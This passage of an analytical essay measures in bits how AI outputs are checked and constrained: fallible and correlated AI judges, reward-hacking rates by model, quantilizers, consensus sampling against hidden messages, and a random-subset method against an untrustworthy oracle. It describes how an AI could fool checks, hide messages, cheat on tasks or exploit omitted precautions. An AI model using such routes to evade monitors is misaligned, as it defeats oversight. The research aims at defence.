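The rarity of plans that achieve a goal is separate from how dangerous those plans are, as an example with invented counts shows. Suppose there are 2³⁰ possible plans, about a billion, all equally likely. For each of four goals, the table gives the number of plans that would achieve it and how many of those would kill people.

| Goal | Plans that achieve it | Deadly plans among them | Bits demanded by success | Base rate of danger |
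|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,048,576 | 16,384 | 10 | 1.6% |
| B | 1,024 | 16 | 20 | 1.6% |
| C | 1,048,576 | 1,032,192 | 10 | 98.4% |
| C, with nobody killed | 16,384 | 0 | 16 | 0% |

Goal B is 1,024 times harder to achieve than goal A, yet a plan that achieves it is no more likely to be deadly. Goal C is as hard to achieve as goal A, but nearly all the plans that achieve it are deadly. The last row is goal C with the added requirement that nobody dies, which takes 6 more bits and removes the danger.

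Bensinger's hopes depend on something like that last row. In the MIRI post, he writes that a safe AI would need to sample from a much narrower space of plans that are powerful enough to succeed but far less dangerous. A plan from that space would score more bits than one from the larger space, so treating narrowness as a sign of danger would mean rating the safer plan as more dangerous.

The table is a special case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is that the plan would succeed:

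odds of harm among successful plans = odds of harm among all plans × (chance that a harmful plan succeeds ÷ chance that a harmless plan succeeds)

Suppose there is one harmful plan for every 2²⁰ harmless ones, because nearly all random plans do nothing. Suppose a harmful plan achieves the goal with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and a harmless plan with probability 2⁻⁷⁰. Knowing that a plan succeeds then multiplies the odds that it is harmful by 2³⁰, so harmful plans outnumber harmless ones by 1,024 to 1 among the plans that succeed. Success requires about 60 bits of optimization. If the goal becomes harder and both probabilities fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, success requires about 160 bits, but the odds of harm are still 1,024 to 1.

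If harmless plans for the original goal succeeded with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ instead of 2⁻⁷⁰, success would still take about 50 bits, but successful harmless plans would outnumber successful harmful ones by 1,024 to 1.

Bensinger's argument needs a correlation between achieving the goal and doing harm, which the ratio in the formula expresses. In bits, the ratio is how much more optimization it takes to succeed harmlessly, which is 30 bits in the first example and 10 in the last. His three reasons support the claim that this number is large for whole-brain emulation, and they may be correct. But none of these posts estimates the number, and it can't be calculated from the narrowness of the target alone.

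## How many bits a fallible check supplies

People who don't know what share of successful plans is deadly can still check each plan before using it. No check catches every bad plan, so the value of a pass depends on how often bad plans get through and how common they were to begin with.

### The odds after a pass

Suppose a fraction *p* of the candidates is good and the check accepts all of those. It also accepts a fraction *e* of the bad ones, which is its false acceptance rate. The good candidates that pass then make up *p* of the total, and the bad ones that pass make up (1 − *p*) × *e*. Therefore:

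odds that an accepted candidate is good = p ÷ ((1 − p) × e)

If 1% of the candidates are good, there are 99 bad ones for every good one. A check that lets through one bad candidate in 99 makes the odds even, and log₂ 99 is 6.6 bits. If only one candidate in ten billion is good, even odds require a false acceptance rate of one in ten billion, or 33.2 bits. So if a fraction p of the candidates are good, a check needs about log₂(1/p) bits before an accepted candidate is as likely to be good as bad. Raising the probability that it is good from 50% to 99% takes another 6.6 bits in both cases.

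These bits measure the strength of the check, −log₂ e, which can differ from the number of bits required to pass it. A check with a false acceptance rate of one in a million has a strength of 19.9 bits. If 1% of the candidates are good, about 1% pass, so passing requires only 6.6 bits. If one in ten billion is good, about one in a million passes, and nearly all of those are bad, even though passing requires 19.9 bits.

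A real check also rejects some good candidates. If it accepts a fraction *g* of them, its strength is log₂(g ÷ e), so a check that accepts half the good candidates and half the bad ones supplies no bits. Rejecting half the good candidates reduces the strength by only one bit, though, and a stricter standard often gains more than that by accepting fewer bad ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) similarly argues that when there are many candidates, an AI verifier can still be useful if it misses some correct solutions, as long as the ones it accepts are reliably correct.

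Checking a prime factor by division is about as strong as a check can be, because division never accepts a number that isn't a factor. Nobody has a check that reliable for a plan to cure cancer.

### Seven bits or thirty-three

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue (his side is collected on LessWrong in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked why it should matter whether 1% of plans are good (about 7 bits) or only one in ten billion (about 33 bits). He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can use an optimizer to search for plans that their method approves of. He thought the main difficulty was producing enough bits, and he saw no clear qualitative difference between 7 and 33. He would have been surprised if someone reached 50 bits and then met a fundamental obstacle.

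Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked how this would work if evaluating a plan means thinking about its consequences for ten hours. He calculated that finding the first plan worth approving would take about 100,000 years if one plan in 100 million is good. At one in ten billion, it would take more than 11 million years. The objection applies even to an evaluator who never makes a mistake, because a stronger check makes a pass more trustworthy but doesn't shorten the search.

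Steinhardt replied that a neural network could learn to imitate the evaluator's judgments and then replace the evaluator while another system trained against it. The evaluator also wouldn't have to wait for a good plan, because it is useful to know which of two bad plans is better. Researchers had already taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Evaluators could also mark the part of a plan they objected to.

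Habryka agreed that comparisons help, but he doubted that they would yield 33 bits in a reasonable time at ten hours each. He added that some answers are easy to recognize but extremely hard to find, such as the input to a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to undo. Steinhardt said his claim covered only the large majority of problems in machine learning. The machine-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are good evidence for Steinhardt's position, but a proof checker takes little effort to run and almost never errs, while Habryka's evaluator takes far more effort and errs more often.

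A commenter called JBlack raised the problem of errors. Suppose the evaluator mistakes a harmful plan for a good one once in a million times. JBlack compared a case with 100 bad plans for every good one and a case with 10⁵⁰. The table adds one good plan in ten billion:

| Good candidates | Bits needed for even odds | What a one-in-a-million check accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | About 10,000 good for each bad one |
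| 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | About 10,000 bad for each good one |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 166.1 | About 10⁴⁴ bad for each good one |

An output that passes this evaluator is almost certainly right at 7 bits but almost certainly wrong at 33. The difference matters for any check whose strength is between 7 and 33 bits.

Steinhardt objected that, by this reasoning, an evaluator who wrongly accepts one bad plan in 128 could never supply more than 7 bits, whereas in practice people get many more by double-checking and combining several sources of information. JBlack agreed that this reduces errors but replied that the checks are "not independent". JBlack's intuition was that, for complicated plans, the number of extra checks would grow faster than the number of bits needed.

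By then Steinhardt had accepted that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and he gave a 50% confidence interval of 1,000 to 100,000 bits for what the task would need. At 1,000 bits, about one plan in 10³⁰¹ is good. No single human verdict could be reliable enough to pick one out, but his method uses many comparisons. Each comparison gives the system at most one bit of information about what people want, so 100,000 bits would require at least 100,000 comparisons, which is a lot of work but not absurd.

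*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a general version of that limit, in which a designer who sends a *k*-bit message can convey at most *k* bits about their preferences. Its conclusion about the total is much less optimistic than Steinhardt's. Under its assumptions, making a fixed, outcome-based objective safe for a very capable AI would take an impractically large number of bits.

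### Measured error rates in bits

AI models now do much of the checking that Habryka imagined doing by hand, and their error rates can be converted into bits. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) compared two ways of using the same model, GPT-5.5, to check an argument written in ordinary language. In the holistic method, the model read the whole argument and judged it. In the structured method, a program first rewrote the argument as a series of states, each listing what had been established so far. Separate judges then checked whether a citation, a calculation or the wording of the problem justified each change from one state to the next.

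The structured method should be especially good at exposing hidden premises, meaning assumptions that an argument needs but never states. In flowing prose they are easy to overlook, but in a list of states they should appear as a change that nothing justifies. To test this, Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 faulty proofs in 15 fields, each with one planted error:

| Planted error | Proofs | Missed by structured judges | Missed by holistic judge |
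|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 3 (3.4 bits) | 12 (1.4 bits) |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 0 | 2 (3.3 bits) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 1 (4.3 bits) | 1 (4.3 bits) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 1 (3.8 bits) | 1 (3.8 bits) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 95 | 5 (4.2 bits) | 16 (2.6 bits) |

The structured judges caught 94.7% of the faulty proofs, and the holistic judge caught 83.2%. As predicted, the gap comes almost entirely from hidden premises. Both results look modest in bits. Even with the structured judges' 4.2 bits, a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being good only if about one candidate in 20 was good to begin with.

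Where the judges missed nothing, the formula gives an infinite number of bits, but only because the sample is small. Catching 20 fabricated citations out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, so it supports a strength of only 2.8 bits. Showing with 95% confidence that a check supplies *b* bits takes about 3 × 2^*b* bad examples with no misses, which is around 400 examples for 7 bits and 26 billion for 33. Testing alone can't realistically establish 33 bits, so anyone who claims that strength needs an argument about how the check works, as there is for division.

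The figures also apply only to candidates like those in the test, because a false acceptance rate is an average over the bad candidates tested. The holistic judge's 2.6 bits come from a test in which a third of the errors were hidden premises. It would have supplied 1.4 bits if all the errors had been hidden premises, and 4.3 bits if they had all been arithmetic errors.

Natural mistakes were harder to catch than planted ones. Saldivar and Slivinski also ran their full system on 185 expert-level exam questions, 30 of which an AI solver with web access had answered wrongly. The system certified eight of the 30 wrong answers, which is 1.9 bits instead of 4.2. It also certified only 97 of the 155 correct answers, which reduces its strength to 1.2 bits. The check raised the odds that an answer was correct from about 5 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

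The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the answer key was open to dispute. When four AI judges reviewed nine certified answers that differed from the key, they consistently sided with the key on only one.

Neither experiment included an AI trained to fool these judges. Such an AI would tend to produce the errors the judges miss most often, so the average over the testers' chosen mix of errors would overstate the strength of the check.

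### Repeating and combining checks

If two checks make their mistakes independently, their bits add up, so two 7-bit checks give 14 bits. Suppose instead that one bad output in 512 contains a flaw that no check of this type can detect. Each check alone still misses one bad output in 128, but together the two miss about one in 503, which is just under 9 bits. The second check adds about 2 bits instead of 7, and further checks add almost nothing, because the total can't exceed log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

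Saldivar and Slivinski's planted errors show how large the overlap can be. The structured judges missed five proofs and the holistic judge missed 16, including four that the structured judges also missed. If an argument had to satisfy both, the combined strength would be log₂(95 ÷ 4), or 4.6 bits, compared with 6.8 bits if their errors were independent. Adding the holistic judge to the structured ones therefore gains 0.3 bits instead of 2.6.

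Both of those checks used the same model, but using different models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items, so each model's error rate corresponds to 1.5 to 1.8 bits. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on the same item about once in 25,000 times, or 14.6 bits. In fact all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, or 4.3 bits. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict.

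Kohli summarizes the overlap with a formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The shared difficulty of some items explains only a small part of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the equivalent of 3.5 independent judges in a panel of ten, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed accounted for the shared errors.

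Checks that work in different ways seem to combine better. On the exam questions, Saldivar and Slivinski compared their system with two models that scored whole answers. Each method accepted 105 answers, of which between seven and nine were wrong. Their system alone accepted 96 correct answers and nine wrong ones. Requiring all three methods to agree left 65 correct answers and two wrong ones, a net gain of 1.6 bits.

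Another approach is to ask the same checker repeatedly. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) gave a customer-service chatbot a secret password and attacked it with a prompt that made it leak the password in 11 of 50 replies. Several runs of a similar model then voted on each reply, and the chatbot wrote a new one if too few approved. The checkers approved 95% of safe replies and 18% of leaks, so one vote supplied about 2.4 bits.

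Watts and Sokol required four approvals out of six to accept a reply. If all leaks were equally convincing, 2.2% of the accepted replies should have leaked the password. Allowing for some leaks being more convincing than others raised the prediction to 4.2%. The measured rate was 3.2%, or 32 in 1,000. The difference between the two models matters more when the target leak rate is lower. Reaching a rate of one in a trillion would take 41 times the resources of an unchecked reply under the simpler model and about 160 times under the other.

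Watts and Sokol's proof that more voting keeps reducing failures requires some safe reply to have a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. Suppose the checkers approve the best safe reply 95% of the time and a persuasive unsafe one 99% of the time. If a reply needs 100 approvals out of 100, the safe reply passes 0.6% of the time and the unsafe one 37%, about 62 times as often. Repeated votes average out a checker's random mistakes but amplify its consistent ones. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the proof's condition when the number of possible replies is astronomically large.

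Repeated reading of code gives similarly uneven results. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a cross-vendor auditor detected 19.3 percentage points more of the faulty changes in eight readings than in one, while a same-vendor auditor gained only 1.8 points. Because a single objection was enough to block a change, the extra readings also blocked more correct changes, reaching 16% of them after eight readings.

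### Sampling until something passes

A user who can easily generate candidates may keep trying until one passes. More attempts make it more likely that something gets accepted, but they don't improve the odds in the formula. If 1% of an AI's answers to some question are good, and the check accepts all of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, an accepted answer has a 17% chance of being good, whether it was the first attempt or the thousandth.

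*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 finding that this ceiling applies to AI-written programs. Wrong programs that pass the tests limit how accurate repeated sampling can be, and the best number of attempts is often small. The false acceptance rate was also strongly correlated with the model's single-try accuracy, so a figure measured with one model's programs may be wrong for another's, even with the same tests.

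A long search also gives reason to doubt the answer it finds. Needing many attempts suggests that good answers to that question are rare, and the rarer they are, the more likely an accepted answer is to be bad. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions.

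Of the solutions accepted after two attempts, 28% were wrong. That share rose to 35% after three or four attempts and 49% after five to eight, so the odds that an accepted solution was good fell from about 2.6 to 1 to roughly even. Estimates from two AI judges, based on the same kind of sample, also rose with the number of attempts but were too low, at 24% and 13% for five to eight attempts.

Steinhardt's proposal goes beyond sampling by training the AI on the verdicts. Training makes accepted outputs more common, which answers Habryka's objection about cost, but this includes bad outputs that pass. Suppose 1% of an AI's outputs are good, and the check accepts every good output and one bad output in 99. Half the accepted outputs are then bad. If training makes the AI produce only accepted outputs, in their original proportions, half of its outputs will still be bad and all of them will pass.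 The check supplied 6.6 bits before training but supplies none afterwards, so the user needs another check that was not used in training.

Errors can also build up when a system uses accepted results as material for its next attempts. *NOVA* (2026) models this for automated scientific discovery. Once a false result is accepted, it affects what the system generates later, and the new results can repeat the error. In the model, keeping false results out takes more and more checking as the system approaches the limit of what it can discover.

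### Agents that pass without doing the task

The share of an AI's passes that are genuine also depends on how readily it takes shortcuts. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published measurements of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without completing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's explanation that models often learn to do this in training, because they are rewarded for passing a check even when they pass by a shortcut.

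According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

These rates measure how often a model cheats, so they are not false acceptance rates, which measure how often a check accepts bad work. But they show how much the meaning of a pass depends on which model produced the output. Suppose a test accepts every cheat and, generously, that every run without cheating is a genuine success. The odds that a pass from GPT-6.2 Astra is genuine are then 124 to 1, whereas a pass from Gemini 3.8 Flash is more likely than not to be a cheat. To bring Gemini 3.8 Flash up to Astra's odds, the user would need another check that supplies 7.7 bits against cheating, which is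 more than any of the judges above supplied.

Even at the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of tasks, an agent that does 100 tasks a day will cheat at least once on more than half of days, if each task carries the same independent risk. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

The rates also vary with the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it was still the most honest model on the CheatBench list, where Grok was at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the tendency, but warned that training may inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. UK AISI, the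 British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor can also miss cases.

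## When a small choice among accepted outputs is enough

A check that never makes a mistake still guarantees only what it tests for. An examiner who marks the hospital plan perfectly against ten questions could accept a plan that moves the intensive-care patients before the new building has oxygen, if none of the questions is about oxygen. Even when the false acceptance rate is zero, the chance of harm depends on how common harmful outputs are in the accepted set and how strongly the AI can favour them.

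### Two limits on harm

Let *d* be the base rate of danger, the chance that an accepted output drawn at random would do serious harm. Suppose the AI is never more than 2^*b* times as likely to give any particular output as the random draw is. The probability of each harmful output then rises by a factor of at most 2^*b*, and so does their total:

chance of harm ≤ 2^*b* × *d*

If *d* is 1/2, one bit is enough to make harm certain, because the AI can double the probability of every harmful output and never give a harmless one. If *d* is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, one bit raises the limit on the probability of harm only to 2⁻⁷⁹. Even 70 bits raise it only to about 0.1%, and making harm certain takes at least 80. No tighter limit is possible without further assumptions, because an AI could multiply the probability of every harmful output by 2^*b* and give harmless ones less often to compensate.

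A simple way to hold an AI to *b* bits is to draw 2^*b* accepted outputs at random and let it pick one. The table shows the chance of harm if the AI picks a harmful candidate whenever there is one:

| Base rate of danger | 1 candidate (0 bits) | 2 candidates (1 bit) | 1,024 candidates (10 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 75% | Practically 100% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 64% |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁹ | 2⁻⁷⁰ |

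In the first row, one bit gives 75% instead of certainty because both candidates are harmless a quarter of the time.

Dalrymple's last method would limit the KL divergence between the AI's behaviour and a fair draw. That limits only an average, which is a much weaker guarantee than limiting every output. Let *h* be the AI's chance of doing harm. Sorting the outputs into just two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the divergence, so if the divergence is at most *b*:

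*h* × log₂(*h* ÷ *d*) + (1 − *h*) × log₂((1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *d*)) ≤ *b*

The parts of the left side that involve only *h* add up to at least −1, because the answer to a yes-or-no question never carries more than one bit. The part with 1 − *d* is never negative, so we can drop it. That leaves *h* × log₂(1 ÷ *d*) − 1 ≤ *b*, and therefore:

chance of harm ≤ (*b* + 1) ÷ log₂(1 ÷ *d*)

With an average of one bit and *d* = 2⁻⁸⁰, the limit is 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5%. This formula overestimates a little, and the longer one gives a true maximum of about 1.4%. An AI reaches that maximum by imitating a fair draw 98.6% of the time and giving a harmful output the rest of the time. Harmful outputs are then about 2⁷⁴ times as likely as in a fair draw, but the average stays at one bit because the AI gives them so rarely.

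At one output a day, a 1.4% risk per output gives an even chance of harm within 50 days. To reduce the risk per output to one in a million, the average divergence would have to be below about 0.00006 bits. Developers commonly penalize average divergence when they train language models, so they are probably more likely to get the weaker guarantee.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, designed a system that would obey the stronger limit, and named it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with an AI told to win money on the stock market. If it simply maximizes its winnings, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

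A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks them by expected winnings, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random. With *q* = 1/1,024, no action becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it was among the traders, which is a cap of 10 bits. If a trader's action would crash the market once in a billion times, the quantilizer's would do so at most about once in a million. The same limit applies to every other kind of harm, including kinds nobody foresaw.

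The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. If human traders often caused crashes, a quantilizer could make crashes 1,024 times as likely, up to certainty. The cap also applies only to each draw. If the quantilizer draws 100 actions separately, at 10 bits each, the whole sequence can depart from ordinary trading by 1,000 bits, even though each action looks fairly normal. Drawing complete plans would avoid this, but it requires a safe distribution over complete plans.

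A check can take the place of the ranking. If the top fraction is exactly the accepted set, a quantilizer makes a fair draw from that set and uses none of its discretion. Taylor's limit then becomes a limit on the base rate of danger:

*d* ≤ share of harmful outputs in the base distribution ÷ share of outputs that pass

If one output in a billion is harmful and the check requires 10 bits, *d* is at most about one in a million. If the check requires 60 bits, the formula allows *d* to be anything up to 100%, whether the output is a harmless proof or a deadly plan. So a low bit count relative to a safe base distribution is evidence of safety, while a high count means only that this evidence is missing.

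Taylor's design protects against a badly chosen score, such as one that counts winnings but leaves out crashes. It assumes that the machine actually makes the random draw, which is a strong assumption about an AI that might have goals of its own.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume instead that some of the available models are safe, but nobody knows which. They address harm that inspection can't reveal. For example, a model can hide a message in a picture so that provably no efficient test of the picture will detect it. But the model that hid the message was far more likely than an ordinary model to produce that exact picture, and this difference is visible in the models' probabilities.

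Their method uses *k* models, of which at least *s* should be safe. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it, then finds the probability that each of the *k* models would have given the same output. It accepts the output with probability:

average of the *s* smallest probabilities ÷ average of all *k* probabilities

The method abstains if it hasn't accepted anything after *R* rounds. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third always gives a harmful output that each safe model would give with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. The method accepts that output with probability about 3 × 2⁻⁸⁰. If two models would each give some other answer 1% of the time and the third never would, the method accepts that answer 75% of the time.

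Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of harm, the chance of harm is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. They also show that the unsafe models have no more influence than they would if they could only pick one of *R* outputs drawn from the safe models, or none. That is a choice among *R* + 1 options, or log₂(*R* + 1) bits, which is 2.3 bits when *R* = 4.

One of their experiments shows how much the result depends on *d*. Each output was a string of 64 binary digits, and one of three sources always hid a short secret in its strings. Any string containing the secret counted as unsafe. The method could do little to suppress a one-digit secret, because a harmless source produces it by chance half the time. It strongly suppressed a 16-digit secret, which a harmless source produces only about once in 65,536 times.

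A second experiment used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, with two ordinary sources and one that hid an invented credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The researchers also made the source that hid numbers easy to catch, because they intended the experiment as a sanity check.

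The hardest assumption to satisfy is probably that the safe models overlap, meaning they give the same outputs with similar probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. Reducing that chance below 1% can take 44 rounds, which raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average. In long texts the overlap may shrink exponentially with length, because two models rarely choose the same thousand words. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap in tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

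Requiring agreement also means giving up outputs that only one model could have produced. The researchers accept this because a lone "genius" model might also be the malicious one. If only one model can find a proof of a hard theorem, the method will nearly always abstain, though a machine-checked proof is the kind of output that least needs this protection.

The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so the bits add up over repeated use. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), says the original method only partly controls risk. Its version tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a particular task.

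### Accepting only a random subset

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, imagines a powerful, untrustworthy oracle that will find an acceptable answer if it can, but may prefer one that also serves a goal of its own. He would rather nobody built such an oracle, and offers his method as a last resort.

Let *S* be the set of accepted answers and *D* the dangerous ones among them. Before asking the question, the user picks a random subset containing one in every *m* possible answers, and the check now also requires the answer to be in that subset. If *m* is much larger than |*D*| but smaller than |*S*|, the subset will probably contain some answers from *S* but none from *D*.

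Fischer first proves that the probability of at least one dangerous answer surviving is at most |*D*| ÷ *m*, where |*D*| is the number of dangerous answers. This is because each one survives with probability 1/*m*, and the chance that at least one does can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The second claim is that about |*S*| ÷ *m* accepted answers usually remain. The proof treats the survival of each answer as a separate random event and adds up the variances. The total variance is less than the expected number of survivors, so the actual number is unlikely to be far from the expected one, and the chance that no accepted answer survives is less than *m* ÷ |*S*|.

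Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ answers would pass the check, 2¹²⁰ of them are dangerous, and the subset keeps one answer in 2¹⁶⁰:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 2²⁰⁰ | About 2⁴⁰ |
| Dangerous answers | 2¹²⁰ | Almost certainly 0 |
| The AI's discretion | 200 bits | About 40 bits |

The chance that a dangerous answer survives is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and the chance that no accepted answer survives is also below 2⁻⁴⁰. The general limit on harm gives the same bound, because the base rate of danger is 2¹²⁰ ÷ 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰ and 40 bits of discretion can raise that to at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Before the user added the condition, an AI with 200 bits of discretion could have given a dangerous answer every time.

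Nobody could write out a random subset of so many answers, so Fischer specifies it with a hash function, a rule that converts any answer into a number from 0 to *m* − 1. The subset consists of the answers that convert to 0. For example, the user could make up 160 tests. Each test adds up a random selection of the answer's binary digits and requires the total to be even or odd, as decided by a coin toss. An answer passes all 160 with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰. The proofs require only that the hash values of any two answers be independent of each other, and these tests guarantee that.

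This is also easier to verify than a fair draw, because the user supplies the randomness and can quickly confirm that the answer is in the subset. As *m* approaches the number of accepted answers, only about one of them remains in the subset on average, so the AI has almost no choice. *How to safely use an optimizer* notes that the result then approximates a quantilizer. The disadvantage is that a truly random subset would then contain no accepted answer about 37% of the time.

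In practice, *m* is hard to choose because we don't know how many answers are accepted or dangerous. Fischer suggests estimating the number of accepted answers from similar problems with known solutions. He expects the number of dangerous answers to be many orders of magnitude smaller, because devising a plan to take over the world is so hard.

Rewording makes *m* harder to choose. Suppose each answer in the example can be phrased in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. There are then 2³⁰⁰ accepted texts, of which 2²²⁰ are dangerous. The base rate of danger is still 2⁻⁸⁰, but a subset that keeps one text in 2¹⁶⁰ now retains about 2⁶⁰ dangerous texts. The AI could keep rephrasing a dangerous plan until one version passed. The user would have to choose a much larger *m* or first convert every answer to a standard form, as Dalrymple suggested for a similar problem.

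Lowering *m* and asking again when the oracle finds nothing is risky, though tempting. In the original example, lowering *m* to 2¹¹⁰ would let about a thousand dangerous answers back in, and an oracle aiming to give one of them would only have to withhold its harmless answers until then. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles to guard against this, but notes that the comparison fails if they all adopt the same strategy. One commenter calculated that choosing whether to answer gives the oracle one bit per question, and wondered whether a kilobyte would be enough for it to conquer the world. Fischer replied that the true figure could be considerably worse if the oracle tricked people into asking many questions or relaxing the condition too far.

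### Harm by omission

Fischer's example depends on dangerous answers being rare. He argues that an answer is dangerous only if something selected it to serve a hostile goal, and that few answers can be so highly optimized for a second purpose. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed this in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*. Gwern argued that computer systems are insecure by default and that making one secure takes deliberate work, so a plan can be dangerous simply because it leaves that work out.

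In his example, someone asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan is sound, and the oracle never thinks about taking over the world. But the plan omits securing the database that stores the project's files, because security has nothing to do with curing cancer. A copy of the oracle leaks, and strangers remove its safety training and use it however they like. Asking for the plan dozens of times wouldn't help, since nearly every version would have the same gap.

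Another commenter described an omission that doesn't involve computers. Someone could give James Watt, who improved the steam engine, a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. The plant would work as he wanted, and he wouldn't know to ask about radioactivity.

Fischer accepted the distinction between harm the oracle plans and harm it fails to prevent, but thought that removing planned harm was extremely useful by itself. He argued that ordinary leaks and accidents should be much easier to handle than a superintelligent adversary. In this case, he said, people could keep the oracle off the internet and carry out the plan on a different computer. Gwern replied that people might also have expected to keep language models off the internet, but had connected them anyway. Fischer agreed that his method does not prevent this.

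Gwern then argued that a high base rate of danger makes even one bit of hostile choice serious. Suppose the cancer plan needs a database, and two respectable products would work equally well. One has weaker default security, so plans that use it are more likely to leak. An oracle with a single two-way choice could pick the less secure one every time and truthfully praise its flexibility. Reviewers would see that all the plans agreed and find nothing suspicious in any of them.

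Another commenter objected that Gwern had given the oracle "an important bit", while Fischer's method wouldn't let the oracle decide which bit to control. If the random subset leaves two answers, the oracle chooses between two whole plans, and both might use the same database. The commenter thought that a free choice of database would amount to far more than one bit. Fischer agreed, and added that measuring optimization in bits is much subtler than it first appears.

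The reply is correct about which choices Fischer's method leaves open, but it offers little reassurance in Gwern's example, because "far more than one bit" is true only if the bad option is rare. Suppose half the accepted plans use the weaker product and, for simplicity, all of those leak. Then *d* is 1/2, and two random plans include at least one that leaks 75% of the time. With seven random plans the figure is over 99%, and choosing among seven takes 2.8 bits. If only one accepted plan in a million used the weaker product, the oracle would need about a million candidates, or 20 bits, to have a good chance of finding one.

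Gwern and Fischer therefore disagree mainly about *d*. If half of 2²⁰⁰ accepted answers are dangerous, a subset of one in 2¹⁶⁰ contains about 2⁴⁰ answers, and half of those are dangerous too. No choice of *m* helps, because *m* would have to fall between the number of dangerous answers and the number of accepted ones, and those numbers are too close together.

Both views could be right about the same piece of software. Fischer thinks his method suits the problem of a hostile AI hiding an elaborate backdoor in a program, since very few valid programs would contain one. Ordinary security holes are far more common, so restricting the choice to a random subset of valid programs would probably exclude the backdoors but leave the holes about as common as before.

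The base rate is also higher for more ambitious requests. Fischer warns that his method fails if most ways of meeting the goal are unsafe, as they would be for an AI that had to make 10³⁰ paperclips. A later commenter expected the same problem with any plan drastic enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, because most such plans involve technology that could easily take over the world. The commenter still thought the method looked very useful for smaller tasks. If Bensinger is right that nearly all successful plans for whole-brain emulation are deadly, even a perfectly random choice among them would probably kill everyone.

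The obvious remedy for Gwern's database is to make the check require security. If half the accepted plans are secure, this requirement adds one bit and removes a danger that 160 bits of random conditions would leave in place. But whoever writes the check has to think of including it. Suppose a plan needs 40 independent precautions, half the accepted plans lack each one, and lacking any of them is enough to cause serious harm. If the check requires only 39 of the 40, *d* is still 1/2 among the plans it accepts, and an AI that knows about the omitted precaution needs only one bit to exploit the omission.

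## What knowing how an output was chosen adds to checking it

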